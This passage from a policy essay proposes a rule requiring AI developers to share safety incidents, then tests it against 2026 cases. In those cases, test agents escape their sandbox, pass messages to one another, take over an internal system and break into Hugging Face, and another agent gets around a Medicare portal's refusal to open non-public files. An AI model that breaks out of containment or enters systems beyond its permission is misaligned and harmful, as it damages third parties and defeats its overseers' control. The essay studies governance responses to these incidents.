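Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in 2005. In their model, where firms also compete for customers, sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other. They concluded that sharing is worth more to larger firms and in more competitive industries, which would favor sharing among frontier AI developers. Like the other formal models here, theirs depends on its assumptions, and neither security paper measured what real companies did.

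Whether a developer invests less probably depends on what it receives. A warning about a particular jailbreak saves the developer the work of finding it. A better testing tool makes the developer's engineers more productive, so it may be worth giving them more time to test. A duty that covers testing tools as well as individual flaws should therefore discourage investment less than one that covers only flaws, although the payments discussed earlier may be necessary for the most expensive tools.

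Emery-Xu and colleagues find another kind of free riding when both sides can cause a disaster. If only the winner's technology is dangerous, each side gets the full benefit of its own care whenever it wins. If each side accounts for half the overall safety, it gets less of that benefit and takes less care. With enmity of 0.9 and neither side knowing its own capability, each chooses only 55% as much safety as in the first case, unless it was already choosing the maximum there. AI is closer to the second case, because an agent can still escape from a developer that is losing the race.

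A sharing law therefore needs to require a minimum level of safety work. The law could set a minimum amount of testing for each new model, and the independent auditors discussed earlier could check it. Spending would be a poor measure, since a company could relabel ordinary engineering as safety. The amount of testing required should rise with the model's capabilities, or the most advanced developers could meet the minimum with little effort.

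### Leaders, followers and foreign rivals

A company far ahead gives up the most if it has to share capability, and it will look for ways around the rule. But losing its lead also removes one of its reasons to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's first game, a leader pauses and lets its rival catch up only when the danger outweighs the value of staying ahead. If competitors will get the same technology anyway, the leader gives up less by pausing.

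Followers are harder to predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race behaved less safely when they fell behind. They had much less at stake than a company does, but the result suggests that helping followers catch up could lead them to behave more safely. Helping them could also put the leader under more pressure, as the formula for a narrow lead predicts.

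*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, studies states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. Sharing capability could then lead it to take the risk sooner. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wide gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Sharing capability might therefore be safest between bitter enemies, who are the least likely to agree to it. Competing American companies are probably closer to the moderate case.

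A law that applied only in the United States would leave Chinese developers free to automate their research. Internal model transparency would still weaken the race among American companies, but its author accepts that the United States would lose some of its lead. Each competitor with access would also be another place for spies to steal from.

The author thinks China would probably join, because followers gain from the rule. The author also thinks checking would be simple, because the United States would only have to confirm that American companies could use any model that Chinese researchers use internally. But the United States would first have to know that the model exists. A developer in either country could offer foreigners an older model and keep its best one secret. Finding the hidden model would require inspectors or very good intelligence, much as in AI 2040.

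Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower gives up one dangerous technology in return. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose the benefit by breaking it. For example, American developers might share methods for medical AI as long as Chinese developers didn't let AI systems redesign themselves. When the prize for being first is large, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

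Under this bargain, the follower receives capability only while it holds back. A law that required developers to share the same discoveries unconditionally would give followers that capability without requiring restraint in return. Lawmakers who want to use capability to slow a foreign rival should therefore exclude these discoveries from the general duty to share and save them for negotiations.

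## A draft rule tested on incidents of 2026

The choices in the earlier sections are easier to judge when they are combined into one rule and applied to real events. The draft below is only an illustration, and its deadlines and dollar figures are debatable.

| Clause | Draft rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or spent more than $350 million on broadly capable AI in the past year, counting affiliates | Compute alone misses efficient developers |
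| Disclosing unit | The legal entity that runs the AI laboratory, with its parent liable as a backup. Outside evaluators have three days to tell the developer and the clearing house what they find | The entity can pay a fine, and evaluators may see a failure first |
| Contents | What failed, in what conditions, whether a fix exists, and the fewest examples others need to check for the same fault. No prices, release dates or exact scores on unreleased models | Engineers can look for the fault without learning the sender's plans |
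| Trigger and clock | Three days if a model enters someone else's system without permission. Fifteen days if the developer's controls fail and only luck or an outsider prevents harm. The clock starts when a person or monitor identifies the facts, developers and evaluators must review test logs within three days, and a first notice may be incomplete | Near misses give warning before anyone gets hurt, and unread logs shouldn't delay a report |
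| Route | To the government and a clearing house at the same time. The clearing house warns other covered developers within two days, without naming the sender. The developer also tells the owner of any system its model entered | The notice reaches people whose job is to read it |
| Use limit | Safety and security work only, through a separate security desk | Product teams shouldn't profit from a rival's warning |
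| Protection | No fine for the underlying failure if the developer reports on time and fixes the cause. Victims can still sue | Companies search harder if they can admit what they find |
| Penalty | Up to $5 million for each notice that a developer withholds, delays or falsifies | With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $1 million, twice the cost of reporting in the earlier example |

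If this rule had applied worldwide since January 2026, it would almost certainly have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Past incidents can test its trigger, deadline and reporting route fairly well, but they can't show whether rivals would have obeyed its limit on using shared information.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The tests ran in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. The models got onto the internet, looked for answers to their test, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

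| Date | Who knew what | Notice under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices | Due 10 June |
| 27 June | A monitor raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a cybersecurity test and let the test continue | Due 12 July |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline | Due 20 July |
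| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, apparently without anyone at OpenAI knowing | Due 17 July for the first intrusion, if OpenAI reviews its logs on time |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | None |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is safe | None |
| 19 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | Due 22 July |
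| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face | Two days early |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Rivals learn from the news |

OpenAI came forward quickly once it understood what had happened. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the breach without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. Under the draft rule, it would have been late only because it had not read its logs sooner. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, but it suggests that a three-day log review is feasible with automated monitors.

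The rule would have made more difference to the earlier warning signs. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The draft's 15-day deadline is too long for two of them. The notice for the June alert would have been due during the attack, and the notice for the July outage a week after it. A five-day deadline for any agent that gets outside its test environment would have made these notices due on 2 July and 10 July, before the attack. The May observation would have required a notice 31 days before the attack even under the original draft.

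By 12 June, rivals would have received about a page of information, including that a developer's agents had reached the internet from an environment designed to block access, and that agents in separate tests had been leaving one another messages. Rivals could then have checked their own tests for both problems. The page would not have included a description of the powerful unreleased model that later drove most of the attack.

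Events after 21 July are good evidence that rivals can act on such news. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

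A June notice might have had less effect than the famous break-in Anthropic was responding to, because a page about an unnamed company's wandering agents is easier to put aside. OpenAI's own staff saw the June activity firsthand and let the test continue. The notice might still have helped inside OpenAI, because somebody would have had to explain the activity to outsiders. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't grasp in early July how significant the agents' messages were.

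Several facts that would settle the matter are missing. OpenAI dates the team's observation only to around 26 May, and it isn't clear whom the team told. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work also used other people's exposed logins to write files to Hugging Face. If anyone at OpenAI had noticed, the three-day deadline would have applied and Hugging Face would have heard by 29 May, six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in. Outsiders can't easily check the spring events, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

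### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicine. It got around a refusal from a website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

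Much of the timeline comes from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these messages, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the discovery date.

| Date | Who knew what | Notice under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in eastern Australia) | The agent enters the portal, and apparently nobody notices | Due 24 June, if OpenAI reviews its logs on time |
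| 11 August | OpenAI finds the intrusion while reviewing old test and training runs | Due 14 August |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 27 days late |
| 11 September | Agency staff open the email | None |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency | None |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear | None |
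| 24 September | The government tells the public | Rivals learn from the news |

OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The draft addresses this delay by allowing an incomplete first notice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI's notice was an email of only five paragraphs, and that OpenAI later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

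OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. A clearing house that expected such notices would probably have opened it sooner and could have called the agency.

Rivals would have heard by 16 August that an agent doing ordinary research had broken into a website after being denied access. This would have been new to them, because the incidents that developers had announced in July and early August all came from cybersecurity tests, where the models had instructions to attack something. A rival could then have searched its logs for research agents that kept going after a website denied them access. None of these accounts mentions OpenAI warning another developer before 24 September, though it may have done so privately.

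If OpenAI had read its logs within three days of the intrusion, the notice would have been due before the attack on Hugging Face. But its later review covered billions of runs, too many for people to read, so the draft would have required monitors that could recognise an intrusion in a task unrelated to hacking. OpenAI has not shown that it had such monitors in June.

### Meta, Google and the evaluator they shared

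Irregular, a start-up in Tel Aviv, runs simulated attacks in which AI developers test their models' hacking skills. In some of these tests, models had unintended internet access and entered real companies' systems. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, by Griffin and Metz, reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one outside service. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

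| Date | Who knew what | Notice under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems | Due 6 June at the latest, if Google reviews its logs on time |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular about the intrusions it has found | None from Meta or Google yet |
| Late July | Irregular tells all the affected developers | Due 3 August at the latest |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public | Rivals learn about the faulty tests from the news |
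| 5 August | Meta confirms its case after a press report | Two days after the latest deadline |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case after a press report | 46 days after the latest deadline |

These deadlines apply to notices sent to the clearing house, not to the public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google says it notified authorities, but doesn't name them or give a date. Google also told the three companies, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Meta learned of its case from Irregular, and neither company has said when the intrusion happened.

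By August, the notices from Meta and Google would have added little that rivals could use for repairs. Anthropic had already described the problem, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company had fixed the fault before Anthropic went public. Notices would have been more useful in spring. Anthropic's earliest intrusion dates from April, so a review within three days would have found it by 3 May. Anthropic would have had to report it by 6 May, and rivals would have heard by 8 May. They could have stopped using Irregular's environment or asked Irregular to check it. That might have prevented Gemini's intrusions, depending on when in May they took place.

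For that to work, the warning would have had to name Irregular. The draft keeps the developer's name confidential but not the evaluator's, and being named could ruin a small company that reports its own mistake. But it would be hard to warn an evaluator's other clients without naming the evaluator.

Google said it had no need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked, and Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. The draft rule would still have required Google to give notice, because the model had already entered somebody else's system. It would also have been worth sharing that Gemini stopped, because one of Anthropic's models carried on after recognising that its target was real, and engineers at both companies could have learned from comparing the two.

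Outsiders cannot say how many intrusions there were. Public accounts describe eight: three involving Anthropic's models, three involving Google's, one involving Meta's and one involving OpenAI's. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the last. Some of the intrusions may have hit the same organisation. Irregular called the cases one underlying issue and gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". A clearing house could avoid this dispute by giving the fault one reference number and listing every intrusion under it.

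Within about ten days, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for cases of its own, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic acted voluntarily, so this is evidence that sharing warnings is useful, but not that the law must require it. Sharing slowed when it depended on companies announcing their own cases.

### Changing one clause at a time

The table compares when rivals would have learned of each case. It uses the dates when developers are known to have noticed something, and leaves out the earlier deadlines that a log review would have produced.

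| Version of the rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Google's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (what happened) | 21 July | 24 September | 18 September |
| Draft rule | 12 June | 16 August | 5 August |
| Corporate group owes the duty | 12 June | 16 August | 5 August |
| Only actual harm counts | 25 July | Perhaps never | Never |
| Government relay that takes nine days | 19 June | 23 August | 12 August |
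| Government relay that takes 50 days | 30 July | 3 October | 22 September |

Moving the duty from the laboratory's legal entity to the corporate group changes none of the dates. The delays came from unread logs, slow investigations and an evaluator that didn't know what its tests had done, with no sign that a sister company was hiding anything. On 17 July OpenAI's staff were asking Hugging Face about an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. The staff and the agents were already in the same company, so a group-wide duty would not have helped the staff make the connection. Such a duty may still be useful against a developer that moves its testers into a subsidiary, but none of these three did that.

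Requiring actual harm makes the biggest difference. If a notice were due only when an incident damaged a system or exposed personal or confidential data, the warnings from May to early July would not be sent, and the notice about Hugging Face would reach rivals four days after they had read the news. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that viewing aggregate statistics is not harm, and Google says its model did no harm. The Hugging Face attack did not meet California's much higher threshold, and the other two cases probably would not either.

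The effect of a government relay depends on how quickly the agency works. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute, and a relay that slow would still have been faster than the press in all three cases. According to an audit reported in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, Services Australia notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches over seven years and took at least 50 days to report 117 of them. A 50-day relay would have been slower than the press every time. Services Australia isn't an AI incident agency, and one with its own engineers could be as fast as a clearing house. The law should therefore also set a deadline for whoever passes on the warnings.

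### Too many reports

The draft's definition of a near miss would overwhelm the clearing house with reports about ordinary web browsing, because it treats a website that refuses an agent's request as an outsider preventing harm.

Before the Medicare agent turned to the portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles had earlier described the agent's contacts with the institute and two other government bodies as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The draft would require a separate report for the failed attempt because the institute's website, not OpenAI's controls, stopped the agent.

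Suppose a developer runs a million web-research tasks a day, and in one of every thousand an agent tries another way in after a site refuses it access. Reporting each attempt separately would produce 1,000 reports a day, and at 20 minutes per report, every recipient would need 333 hours a day to sort them. Developers should instead report such attempts as a monthly total, with a separate notice only if the agent gets in or keeps attacking the same site.

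Large reviews of old logs would cause a different surge of notices. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of its 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a billion runs would include more than 42,000 that were part of an incident. The rate for ordinary tasks would presumably be much lower, since Anthropic was looking at hacking tests, but a three-day deadline for each run would still put the heaviest burden on the companies that searched hardest. One notice should cover all the runs with the same cause, and one should cover all the events in a single long attack. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

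### A flaw that nobody has fixed yet

The draft handles flaws in other companies' software badly. While investigating the July outage, OpenAI found a previously unknown flaw in a product it had bought from another company, and told the maker on 6 July. Other AI developers might have been using the same product. Under the draft, they would have received enough detail to check for the flaw, possibly before the maker had a fix ready.

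Warning rivals about the flaw would help them, but a leak would endanger every other business that uses the software, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Without the warning, rivals' test environments remain vulnerable to their own agents, which may find the flaw by themselves, as OpenAI's did.

The clearing house could immediately tell developers to restrict the product, then send the technical details when the maker releases a fix or after 30 days, whichever comes first. Even from the first notice, a dishonest recipient would learn which product to examine. Hospitals and banks that used the product would get no warning, because the rule covers only AI developers.
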